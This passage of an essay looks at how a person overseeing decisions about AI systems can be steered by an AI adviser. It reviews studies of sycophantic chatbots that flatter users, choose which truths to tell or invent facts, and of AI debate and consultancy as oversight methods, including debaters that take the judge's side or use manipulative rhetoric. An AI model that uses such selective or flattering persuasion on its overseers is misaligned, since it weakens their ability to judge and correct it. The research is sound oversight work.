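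Individual readers still become more confident. Imagine a hundred overseers who each start 70 per cent sure that AI systems feel no distress. Before every answer, each tells the chatbot which view she currently leans towards. After a long enough conversation, about 70 will be certain that AI systems feel no distress and about 30 will be certain that they do, whatever the truth is.

### An adviser that tells only the truth

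In this model the chatbot invents its examples, so forbidding falsehoods might solve the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea in simulations. The simulations were meant to explain cases in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people convinced of outlandish beliefs. One organisation had documented almost 300 such cases.

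In their model, a user starts undecided between two answers. In each round she states one of them, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the true answer. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the view she has just stated, and makes something up if neither fact supports it. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and otherwise reasons perfectly.

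Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic, because the opinion the user happened to voice first decided the outcome. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten did measurable harm.

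They then restricted the chatbot to true statements, though it could still choose which of the two facts to report. This restriction reduced the number of users who ended up convinced of the wrong answer, but the number still rose as the chatbot became more sycophantic.

In the model, selection alone can do this. Suppose the systems do feel distress and the user says that they don't. Only 40 per cent of facts support her, but a truthful flatterer that chooses between two facts can agree with her 64 per cent of the time. With ten facts to choose from, it can do so more than 99 per cent of the time. Each supporting fact she hears multiplies her odds by 1.5, as an argument does in the running example.

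One can also calculate when she would be unable to recover after becoming nearly certain of the wrong answer. If the chatbot chooses from two facts and panders to her in more than about 42 per cent of its replies, most of what she hears will support that answer. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate that leading models in 2025 pandered in 50 to 70 per cent of replies.

Warning the user also helped, but again only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and infers how sycophantic it is from its replies. She ended up convinced of a falsehood much less often than a user who had not been warned. She noticed and stopped trusting the chatbot when it flattered her most of the time, but when it flattered her half the time or less, she was still more likely to be convinced of a falsehood than a user with an impartial chatbot. The prosecutor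 in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model could likewise steer a judge who knew his method.

For this suspicious user, a chatbot that only selected which truths to tell was more dangerous than one that also made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selection leaves fewer statistical traces. If they are right, forbidding the adviser to lie makes it safer overall but makes the remaining flattery harder for the overseer to detect.

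The simulated user has no source of information besides the adviser, so she is more vulnerable than an overseer who also reads books and talks to colleagues. Still, both the simulations and the number puzzle suggest that part of an overseer's evidence should be chosen in a way that doesn't depend on her opinion. For example, the adviser could list every relevant fact it found and show her some at random. It would also help if she didn't tell the adviser her current view, although her questions might reveal it.

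### Whether people want an adviser that disagrees

Overseers might not choose these precautions, because people tend to like sycophantic assistants. In 2025 experiments reviewed by Batista and Griffiths, Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with an agreeable AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They rated the agreeable answers as higher quality and were more willing to use that AI again.

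*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about an invented dilemma and an AI's response to it. In the other, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. People whose AI took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that AI more and thought it less biased. So if an overseer thinks her adviser is fair, that may be a sign that it agrees with her.

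*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who complained that ChatGPT would endorse any position, so its praise had become meaningless. Some lost faith in their own work when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. Others valued the support and said it had improved their mental health. The overseer could want encouragement when she is tired and criticism when she is wrong, and an adviser may not be able to tell which she needs.

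A designer can also choose among more than two styles of answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, which presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a challenging one, which questions the user's views. The effect in its title would matter to a reflecting overseer even if her adviser never misled her. If talking to people feels like hard work, she may see less of the colleagues who would have raised objections she didn't ask for.

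An adviser might also try to change the overseer's mind on purpose. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the instructions for AI systems arguing about politics and counted the factual claims in their messages. Instructions that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and methods that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An overseer who asks for facts because she distrusts rhetoric is therefore asking for the material that persuades people best, and she will rarely have time to check all of it.

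### Adding an opponent

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to help people supervise AI systems. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Each system gains by pointing out what the other has misrepresented or left out. The proposal relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it does no better than chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. An overseer with a single adviser is also in much the same position.

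In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in which people, most of them members of a university debate team, played the AI systems. They argued about science fiction stories that the judges had not read, and could show the judges short quotations that software marked as genuine. The judges could ask them questions and decided when to stop. Choosing between two answers, the judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy.

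Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, and consultancies lasted longer, averaging four rounds against 2.7. Judges in consultancies therefore saw more genuine evidence, but they made more mistakes. In about half of those mistakes, the judge had failed to get a crucial piece of evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, evidence that an opponent in a debate would have had every reason to produce.

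The same study found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 replaced the human experts: judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with a single consultant. GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges were more accurate when it defended one than when it defended the right answer. Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4, so the human consultants, who deceived judges 40 per cent of the time when assigned the wrong answer, are probably a better guide to how a dishonest AI adviser would perform today.

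### What judges gained by asking questions

A judge who can question the adviser has one of the main powers of self-directed inquiry. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this helps, using similar stories with AI systems as the experts. Some human judges read a finished debate, while others could comment after each round, ask for clarification and question either side. Both groups were equally accurate.

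This surprised the researchers, who had expected questions to direct the debate towards whatever the judge was unsure about. In Markant and Gureckis's learning experiments, by contrast, choosing helped, but participants always received a true answer. A judge may get an evasive one, and she has to know enough about the story to ask for the passage that matters. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, as in the earlier study, judges' most common mistake was failing to get key quotations from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer.

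Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 78 per cent after a consultancy, compared with 60 per cent when they saw only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive by having them write many arguments and keeping the most convincing. When AI systems were the judges, more persuasive debaters led to more correct verdicts, but more persuasive consultants led to fewer. If the same applies to people, they will be misled more often by a single adviser as it becomes more persuasive, whereas debate will become more useful to them.

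Letting judges decide when to stop had a clearer downside. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In a further 8 per cent, the judge had stopped immediately after changing sides. These shares come from only about two dozen mistakes, and the scoring system slightly penalised every extra round. But the remedy Michael and colleagues suggest would also suit an overseer, who could agree to hear at least one more round after the first and another whenever she changes her mind.

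### When the AI picks its own side

A consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time is less reliable than a real adviser, which normally gives the answer it prefers and is often right. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested "open" consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for, and open debate, in which a second AI argues against that choice. Weaker AI systems acted as the judges.

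Judges followed the AI's choice less often when it had an opponent. That made them slightly less accurate when the AI had chosen correctly, and less likely to accept its answer when it had chosen wrongly. An opponent is therefore most useful when the AI is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer would do far more harm than rejecting a right one. Kenton and colleagues also warn that the usual consultancy is probably easy to beat because the consultant is as likely to be wrong as right.

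Letting an AI choose which side to argue brings back the problem of sycophancy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured AI systems' opinions before letting them choose a side. In both debates and consultancies, the systems tended to pick the side that suited the judge's described character over the one they had favoured, yet they were more persuasive when they defended the view they had favoured. An adviser that can guess the overseer's leaning may therefore argue for it, even when it could have made a better case for the other side.

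### Checking the adviser's answer

*Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways for overseers to check an AI adviser's answers themselves, using hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right 75 per cent of the time.

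In the first study, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question. They got 71 per cent of the answers right, fewer than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. Reading the AI's arguments for both possible answers first, as half of them did, made no clear difference overall but improved accuracy on the questions the AI had got wrong. Other participants corrected the AI by catching it in a contradiction, which would not work against an adviser that was wrong but consistent.

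The second study is closer to a serious inquiry. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using other AI systems. They chose their own searches, and some earned $15 for every correct answer.

After this research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that confirming any part of the answer made people surer of the whole. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so someone who checks it line by line will find plenty to confirm. The overseer could make the same mistake with an adviser's essay on AI distress by looking up its citations, finding them accurate, and concluding that its argument was sound.

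Half the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they investigate. The list didn't help (73 per cent right, against 74 without it), and experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggestions were likely to be useful. Ten further people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also got 73 per cent right. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people in the main study, and two did worse than nearly all 106. Ten people are too few to show whether independent research is better on average, but an overseer who researches a question before hearing the adviser's answer at least can't become attached to that answer during her research.

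Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a supervision method had made human judges more accurate than consulting a modern leading model that chose its own answer did. Outperforming that kind of consultation is a higher standard than the early debate experiments met.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had no opinions about the stories. In 91 per cent of debates they began between 45 and 55 per cent sure. An overseer who has already reached a verdict is more like the judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), who assessed factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptics. They judged each claim, questioned either two opposing AI systems or a single AI consultant, and then judged the claim again.

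Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, while consultancy lowered it from 61 to 60. The gain from debate was about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63 to 56 per cent and raised the sceptics' a little. For the sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could have been due to chance.

The consultancy results also show how steering and entrenchment depend on what the adviser argues.

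| What the consultant argued | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's answer | Right | 135 | 90% |
| The judge's answer | Wrong | 90 | 19% |
| The opposite answer | Wrong | 83 | 75% |
| The opposite answer | Right | 140 | 49% |

Mistaken judges switched to the correct answer three times out of four when the consultant disagreed with them, but only one time in five when the consultant agreed. When a consultant wrongly disagreed with judges who were correct, half of them switched to the wrong answer. Telling an adviser to challenge the overseer would therefore reduce entrenchment but increase steering, unless the adviser challenged her only when she was wrong.

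Debate did better mainly because judges who were already right were less likely to be talked out of their answer. Among those who began at least 70 per cent confident in the correct answer, 13 per cent switched to the wrong one after a debate, compared with 27 per cent after a consultancy. Among those who began equally confident in the wrong answer, a third changed their minds after a debate and 42 per cent after a consultancy, a difference that may be due to chance. There is therefore stronger evidence that an opposing debater keeps a confident overseer from being misled than that it helps one who is already mistaken.

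Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They arranged for about half of their 507 participants to start with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person judged only one case, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. The AI systems were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

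People's accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after they read a debate, but stayed at about 50 per cent after a consultancy. The improvement is encouraging because so many people began with the wrong idea. But with only two answers to choose from, judges were still not much better than chance after a debate. Khan and colleagues' judges did far better after a debate, perhaps because they could trust the quotations. Without a way to verify evidence, an overseer may have little basis for choosing between two fluent accounts.

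The improvement may extend to related claims. Some participants read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same subject. They were right 58 per cent of the time, about as often as people who judged the debated claim itself, although this result could have been due to chance. Combining several judges' verdicts after a debate, with more weight for confident judges, gave the best results, raising accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the case afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

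An overseer with too little time might let an AI judge the debate in her place. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for people. Carro and colleagues got worse results when they instructed AI judges to hold a mistaken belief. Debate reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13 to 8 per cent and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4 to only 20 per cent. An AI judge that copied the overseer's opinions might therefore also copy her reluctance to change them.

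### Style in a debate

Debaters can also win by choosing their words well. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems argue over who was guilty in short detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement and left the other side's unchanged. Some versions used needless jargon or extra length, while others included logical fallacies or were written to make an early impression stick in the judge's mind.

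Across 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers couldn't tell which of the four techniques worked best. They kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may contain less manipulation. On the other hand, the altered side had only its last two speeches to make a difference, and an AI with more practice at winning might find better techniques.

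An opponent can point out a missing fact more easily than it can undo an impression. To protect the overseer, a neutral system could rewrite both sides' arguments in the same plain style and at the same length. That system would also be a curator, but it would have less power than an adviser that chooses the arguments as well.

### From known answers to moral questions

Nearly all of these experiments use questions whose answers the researchers know, because they need those answers to measure accuracy. Such questions also give debaters evidence to cite, such as a line in a story or a published trial. But if two AI systems debate whether it is wrong to delete a system that feels distress, they may agree on every fact, and then neither will have a lie to expose.

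Moral questions also allow an adviser to influence what the overseer thinks she is asking. Michael and colleagues note that when a question is ambiguous, its meaning depends on the judge's values and purposes. Debaters would have to find out what those are, and in doing so could persuade her to accept a framing that leads to an answer against her interests. For example, an adviser might suggest that "Do these systems deserve protection?" really means "Do these systems feel pain as animals do?" If she accepts this as a helpful clarification, she has unknowingly let the adviser choose her question.

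The judges had no stake in which answer was right, and some earned a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to want the truth. An overseer whose organisation would save money by deleting the systems has a reason to want the answer to be "no", and we can't tell from these experiments whether an opponent would still help her. Her adviser may not be impartial either, since it could be one of the systems she is considering protecting.

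The design Liu and colleagues used would still work without a known answer. They altered each side in turn and measured how far the verdicts followed the change, so they didn't need to know who was guilty. Researchers could do the same with a debate about AI protection by assigning the more skilful debater to each side in turn and counting the overseers whose verdicts switched to follow that debater.

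## Courts and deliberative bodies that separate gathering arguments from judging them

Courts heard advocates for opposing sides long before anyone proposed AI debate. Every court has to gather evidence and decide what it proves, and legal systems differ on whether one person should do both.

In adversarial procedure, which the United States and England use, the parties search for the evidence. Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, describes a system that presents conflicting views to an impartial and fairly passive arbiter. Each side's lawyer looks for witnesses, questions them and presents whatever helps the client, while the judge or jury listens and then decides. In inquisitorial procedure, which developed in continental Europe, the judge leads the inquiry. Schünemann, in *Cuestiones básicas de la estructura y reforma del procedimiento penal*, explains that a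 German judge takes the evidence personally and is responsible for making sure it is complete.

An inquisitorial judge is therefore much like an overseer who directs her own inquiry. The judge decides what to ask, whom to hear, in what order, and when she has heard enough. An adversarial judge leaves most of these choices to two curators with opposite aims.

### Fuller's familiar pattern

In a 1958 report for a joint conference of practising lawyers and law schools, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made a well-known argument that judges should not investigate cases themselves. An investigator needs some theory of a case to know what to look for next. Fuller thought that a judge who investigates will therefore soon think she sees a familiar pattern, and will give the case a label she has used before without waiting for further proof. Opposing lawyers keep the question open by insisting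 on different readings of the case, which gives the judge time to notice what is unusual about it. Fuller also doubted that one person could build the strongest case for each side in turn, because that takes some sympathy with each side.

An overseer could make this mistake without avoiding anything. If her first few sources all come from software engineering, she might classify reports of distress as a kind of malfunction and search only for papers about malfunctions, because it wouldn't occur to her to look for anything else.

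Markus writes in *A Theory of Trial Advocacy* that once a tribunal comes to prefer one answer, it becomes an advocate for that answer and stops testing it fairly. He also suspects that people work harder to win a dispute than to investigate one.

But people who want to win also hide things. Jerome Frank, an American judge and the best-known critic of the adversarial system, had made this point before Fuller's report. In *Courts on Trial* (1949), he complained that lawyers coach their own witnesses, confuse honest witnesses on the other side and keep quiet about damaging facts. He compared this to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation. The parties also differ in how much they can spend. A company that wanted to go on deleting AI systems could pay a hundred researchers to argue for "no", while the systems might have nobody to argue for "yes".

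Advocates may also lose the ability to say what they honestly think. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, had people act as prosecutor or defence counsel and found that they played down the evidence against their side. The bias remained after the role ended, when they could earn money by correctly predicting what a court would decide. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that the role distorts lawyers' beliefs, motives and emotions as well as their reading of the evidence. An overseer therefore can't expect her two advocates to drop their roles at the end and tell her who was right.

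Opponents can also settle. Schünemann reports that about 90 per cent of American criminal cases end in a plea bargain, in which the defendant admits guilt without a trial in return for a lighter sentence. Two advocates arguing before an overseer would protect her only if neither could gain by agreeing with the other to leave something out.

### What lawyers find and what they pass on

In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut, the lawyer Laurens Walker and their student Allan Lind began to test these claims. In their first experiment, published in 1972, they led some participants to expect guilt before hearing a case about a fight. This expectation influenced judgments less when two opposing lawyers presented the evidence than when one neutral person did. The result supports Fuller's claim that opposition keeps a case open. But participants only listened in both versions, so the experiment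 did not test his worry about the same person investigating a case and then judging it.

The next experiment, reported in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), tested how people search for evidence. In it, 104 first-year law students prepared a case in which a man had stabbed a friend who had just knocked him to the floor of a tavern. The students spent points to get facts, and each new fact took more points than the last. They then chose which facts to pass to the judge. Some students represented one of the two men and believed they would earn more if he won, while the others had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers controlled whether a quarter, half or three quarters of the facts that students found favoured their side.

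Partisan students bought more facts than neutral students only when the facts were going against them, about 26 on average compared with 20. They then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral students passed on roughly the same mixture of facts they had found.

Lind and colleagues combined the students into pairs to work out what a judge would have received from both lawyers. The table gives the percentage of facts for and against one party. When only one lawyer is partisan, that party is the partisan lawyer's client.

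| Facts the lawyers found | Passed on by two neutral lawyers | Passed on by one partisan and one neutral lawyer | Passed on by two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for, 50 against | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25 for, 75 against | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |

Two partisans thus gave a balanced picture when the evidence was balanced, but made the weaker side look stronger than it was when the evidence was uneven. This happened because the student with the weaker case bought more facts. That student bought 27.5 on average, a quarter of them helpful, and so had about 7 to present. The opponent bought 17, three quarters of them helpful, and so had about 13. If both had bought the same number, the judge would have received facts for each side in their original proportions.

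Whether it is good to help the less-supported side this way depends on why the evidence was lopsided. Suppose an overseer's researchers find three arguments against protecting AI systems for every one in favour. If neutral researchers pass on ten arguments in that ratio, her confidence in the case for protection falls from 30 per cent to about 5. If partisans pass on ten in the ratio from the table, it falls only to about 12. In the running example, all forty arguments would leave her at 30, so the partisans bring her closer to the right answer. But if the full set of arguments ran three to one against protection, the neutral researchers would have given her the more accurate picture.

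Pitting one partisan against a neutral lawyer is a worse arrangement, because the result always leans towards the partisan. When three quarters of the facts already favoured the partisan's client, 88 per cent of the facts the judge received did. If the arguments about AI protection are evenly balanced and the only partisan wants a "yes", a list of six arguments for and four against raises the overseer's confidence in "yes" from 30 per cent to 49. An impartial research assistant therefore doesn't cancel out a lobbyist's influence on her.

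Every kind of pair gave the judge roughly 18 to 20 different facts, so adversarial pairs did not bring out more evidence in total. This counts against the common claim that partisans uncover more. The experiment left out most of what Frank objected to, since all the students paid the same prices and none could invent a fact or pressure a witness.

### Judges who have read the file

In German criminal cases, police and prosecutors compile a file, and a judge reads it to decide whether a conviction is likely enough to justify a trial. The same judge then questions the witnesses in court. Schünemann believes that judges who form an opinion from the file tend to look for confirmation of it at trial and to align themselves with the prosecutor.

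Schünemann and the psychologist Wolfgang Bandilla tested this at the University of Mannheim in the 1980s. Barton (1993), in *Der Zeitpunkt des Beweisantrages unter Berücksichtigung des Inertia-Effektes*, describes three of the experiments for defence lawyers. In one, 45 judges read either an incriminating file or an ambiguous one, and then all read the same ambiguous trial record. Those who had read the incriminating file convicted more often and were surer of their verdicts.

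This result alone doesn't show faulty reasoning. A Bayesian who had read an incriminating file would also carry that evidence forward, though German law requires the judge to base the verdict on the trial. The results of another of the experiments are harder to excuse. In it, 35 judges and prosecutors went through a computerised trial in which a defence witness appeared near the end. Some of them had read the whole file a few days earlier, and they convicted significantly more often than the rest. They also remembered the defence witness's evidence less well, and attributed to him things he had never said.

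In the remaining experiment, 34 trainee lawyers read a file and a trial record. Some read a version in which a surprise witness appeared at the end and accused the main prosecution witnesses of lying as part of a plot. Of those who read this testimony, 80 per cent convicted, compared with 68 per cent of the others. The gap is about two people and could easily be chance. But those who read the accusation also rated the accused witnesses as significantly more credible. Barton concludes that a defence lawyer with an ambiguous case should present it early, before the judge has settled on a view, instead of saving it for a dramatic finish.

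Barton raises several doubts. These experiments used deliberately contradictory evidence from unreliable witnesses, and he expects much less distortion where there is solid technical proof. In cases with several judges, most of them have not read the file. Research on American juries also found that whichever side speaks last has an advantage. Other results are more favourable to preparation. In an experiment with 40 trainee lawyers and 40 other students, those who received 20 selected items of information before a simulated hearing seemed to distort the evidence less, especially the trainees.

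A larger and more recent experiment found only a small bias. In it, 143 German judges and prosecutors received a case that pointed to one suspect, followed by witness testimony that either supported or contradicted that suspicion. They rated the conditions of the witness's observation as worse when the testimony contradicted the suspicion, although the conditions were identical. Their ratings of the witness's trustworthiness and the statement's reliability did not differ.

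The Mannheim work nevertheless led to a proposal that suits self-directed inquiry. Schünemann and Bandilla (1989), in *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, argued that the best results come from a judge who actively conducts the trial but knows nothing about the case beforehand. Neither the German nor the American system works this way. An overseer who followed this proposal would keep the power to ask questions but refuse the introductory dossier, because whoever wrote it would have chosen the pattern she sees first. She would learn the subject more slowly, and some of her early questions would be poor.

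### Judges who have already acted

People can also become attached to a view by acting on it. In *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019) found that Swedish prosecutors could argue against their own suspicions before bringing charges, and were reasonably balanced when deciding whether to charge. Once they had charged someone, they leaned more towards guilt.

The same researchers studied Swedish judges, who may order a suspect's detention and later decide whether that person is guilty. They gave 64 judges eight scenarios. In some, the judges decided about detention themselves, and in others they learned what a colleague had decided. The judges trusted detained defendants less in general. When they had ordered the detention themselves, they also rated the evidence of guilt as stronger and were more likely to convict than when a colleague had.

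Part of this difference may come from selection. Judges who ordered detention presumably already thought the evidence was strong, while those who learned of a colleague's order may have disagreed with it. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of making a decision from the reasons for making it.

A second experiment tested a remedy that keeps the same judge. Eighty law students rated the evidence, some piece by piece and then as a whole, others only as a whole. Those who rated each piece first thought the evidence was weaker overall, but the method did not change their verdicts. Lidén and colleagues therefore see more promise in changing the person who decides.

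If the AI is meant to serve what the overseer herself approves of, she must make the final judgment, but she can avoid committing to a view early. Someone else should make any interim decisions that are needed, such as whether a company may keep deleting AI systems while she reflects.

### Real and appointed dissenters

The Catholic Church used to appoint an official called the devil's advocate to argue against making someone a saint. Organisations have copied the idea by asking one member of a group to attack whatever the group prefers. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey compared such appointed critics with people who really disagreed. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to make a business decision. In some groups all three members had privately favoured the same option, while in others one member had favoured a different one. Some groups of each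 kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then measured how one-sidedly each group looked for further information.

Real disagreement reduced the bias more than the devil's advocate did. It seems to have worked partly by making groups less confident in their choice. A group that knows its critic is playing a part can appreciate how well the critic argues and feel that hearing the criticism was enough.

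A devil's advocate has the curator's power to choose the objections, and a lazy or timid one can leave out the best. With real dissenters, whoever picks the group has that power. An overseer who leans towards "no" might choose a dissenter who wants only slightly better treatment for AI systems, and never meet anyone who thinks deleting them is killing. A real dissenter may also want to win, and so could steer her.

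### Considering the opposite

An overseer can try to supply the opposing view herself. In an earlier experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty had each found fault with the study they disliked. When Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated that experiment in 1984, they told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if exactly the same methods had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more than the first.

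People who want to be fair usually think they already are, so telling them to be fair doesn't give them anything to do differently. If they imagine the opposite result, they have a specific comparison to make. In a parallel experiment, the same approach also helped people who were choosing questions to test an impression of someone's personality, so it can improve the search for evidence as well as the judgement of it.

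With this remedy the overseer still chooses everything she reads, which makes it the one most compatible with self-directed inquiry. It is also limited for that reason, because she can't imagine the opposite result for a study she has never heard of. Lord and colleagues found that material drawing attention to the opposite possibility also helped, but somebody has to choose that material.

### Briefing papers that opponents have agreed

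A deliberative poll relies on people who disagree to gather the arguments that participants consider. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had a good chance to consider it. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and invite them to meet for a few days. Participants receive a briefing paper that an advisory group, with members from the opposing sides, has checked for balance. They discuss it in small groups with a moderator, agree on questions, and put them to experts who disagree with one another. They then answer the survey again.

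In 2019, more than 500 American voters met in Texas for an event of this kind called America in One Room. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. It isn't clear which part of the event caused this, since the briefing paper, the experts and several days of polite contact with other voters could each have contributed. The shift also doesn't show that participants' views became more accurate.

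An agreed briefing paper does prevent a curator from steering the overseer by pairing strong arguments on one side with weak ones on the other. In the earlier example, a curator moved the overseer from 30 per cent to 85 per cent with five strong arguments for protection and five weak ones against. An opponent on the advisory group would have insisted on five strong arguments against. If each of those had halved her odds, she would have stayed at 30 per cent.

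The curator still has power, however. The organisers choose the topic and the members of the advisory group, who decide what goes into the paper. Participants control only the questions they put to the experts. The group may also agree to leave out a view that none of its members holds. A group of AI companies and campaigners for AI protection, for example, might debate whether deleting a system harms it and never ask whether it was wrong to build the system.

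### Whether reflection works better in company

All of these institutions bring in other people, on the assumption that individuals judge badly alone. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith defends a general version of that assumption in *On Reflection* (2012). *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) finds two separate arguments in the book and replies to both.

Kornblith argues first that reflection can be reliable only if people can tell why they hold their beliefs, and psychologists have found that they often can't. In a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers strongly favoured whichever stockings were at the right-hand end of a row. They said they had chosen for the knit or the workmanship and did not mention position. An overseer who asks herself why she leans towards "no" may likewise give a respectable reason that had no influence on her.

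Ambardekar answers that people can correct a biased judgment without knowing that it was biased. A detective whose prejudice leads him to suspect the butler might review the evidence and see that a businessman framed the butler. He would then have corrected his mistake without learning where it came from. This reply works for the detective because he already had the evidence that cleared the butler. But an overseer who has read seven arguments for her own side and three for the other could carefully reread all ten and still be missing the ones she needs.

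Kornblith also argues that reflection seldom changes people's minds for the better. They remember evidence that supports their existing beliefs, look for more of it, and find fault with the rest. They then hold those beliefs more firmly because they think they have checked them. Kornblith calls such reflection "self-congratulation".

Ambardekar accepts this for the sake of argument about people who reflect alone, but denies that it applies to people who reflect together, because they meet objections more often and find them harder to dismiss. People are also much better at criticising others' arguments than their own. Trouche and colleagues showed this in 2016 by giving people their own earlier arguments and presenting them as someone else's. More than half of those who did not notice rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid.

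An overseer working alone could use this result. Her assistant could reword arguments she wrote a month ago and mix them, unsigned, with other people's. The result also bears on Christiano's simulated person, who might reflect in a community of copies. The copies would share the same blind spots, but they might still catch mistakes in each other's work if they didn't know who had written it.

Ambardekar's most striking evidence comes from puzzles. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Most people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Working alone, 83 per cent of people get at least one of three such questions wrong. According to a book that Ambardekar cites, nobody does in groups of three or more. But one person who sees the answer to such a puzzle can quickly prove it to the others, and nobody can prove in the same way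 that deleting an AI system wrongs it.

On moral questions, Ambardekar relies on history. Decades of pamphlets, meetings and parliamentary debates helped turn British opinion against slavery, while similar debates in the United States failed to settle the matter and a civil war followed. Such cases show that moral argument can succeed, but not how often it does. People also select these cases in hindsight, using values they inherited from the winning side.

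Ambardekar claims only that Kornblith hasn't shown reflection with others to be unreliable, not that it is reliable overall. It seems to work best when members of a group approach a problem differently and disagree moderately. Like-minded groups tend to become more extreme, and people who disagree too deeply may come to regard each other as irrational or wicked. So the benefit depends on who takes part, and an overseer who chooses the participants can pick people who suit her, just as she can with books. If someone else chooses them, that person can steer her.

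### How closely an overseer resembles a court

Courts have protections that an overseer would have to build for herself. Witnesses take an oath and can go to prison for lying. Rules of evidence exclude some material that would mislead more than it informs, and each side can question the other's witnesses. An overseer could apply similar rules to factual claims, for example by refusing any report on AI distress unless its researchers share their data and answer questions. Rules for excluding moral arguments are harder to devise, because a rule against appeals to emotion, for example, might exclude the only arguments that convey what suffering is like.

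In a criminal trial, the charge also fixes the question. The judge decides whether the defendant did what the charge alleges, under a law somebody else wrote, and she must acquit if reasonable doubt remains. Nobody has written a comparable rule for an overseer who finds the arguments about AI protection evenly balanced. Whether to allow deletion in that case is itself a moral question. She should probably settle it before she reads the arguments, while she doesn't yet know which side the rule will help.

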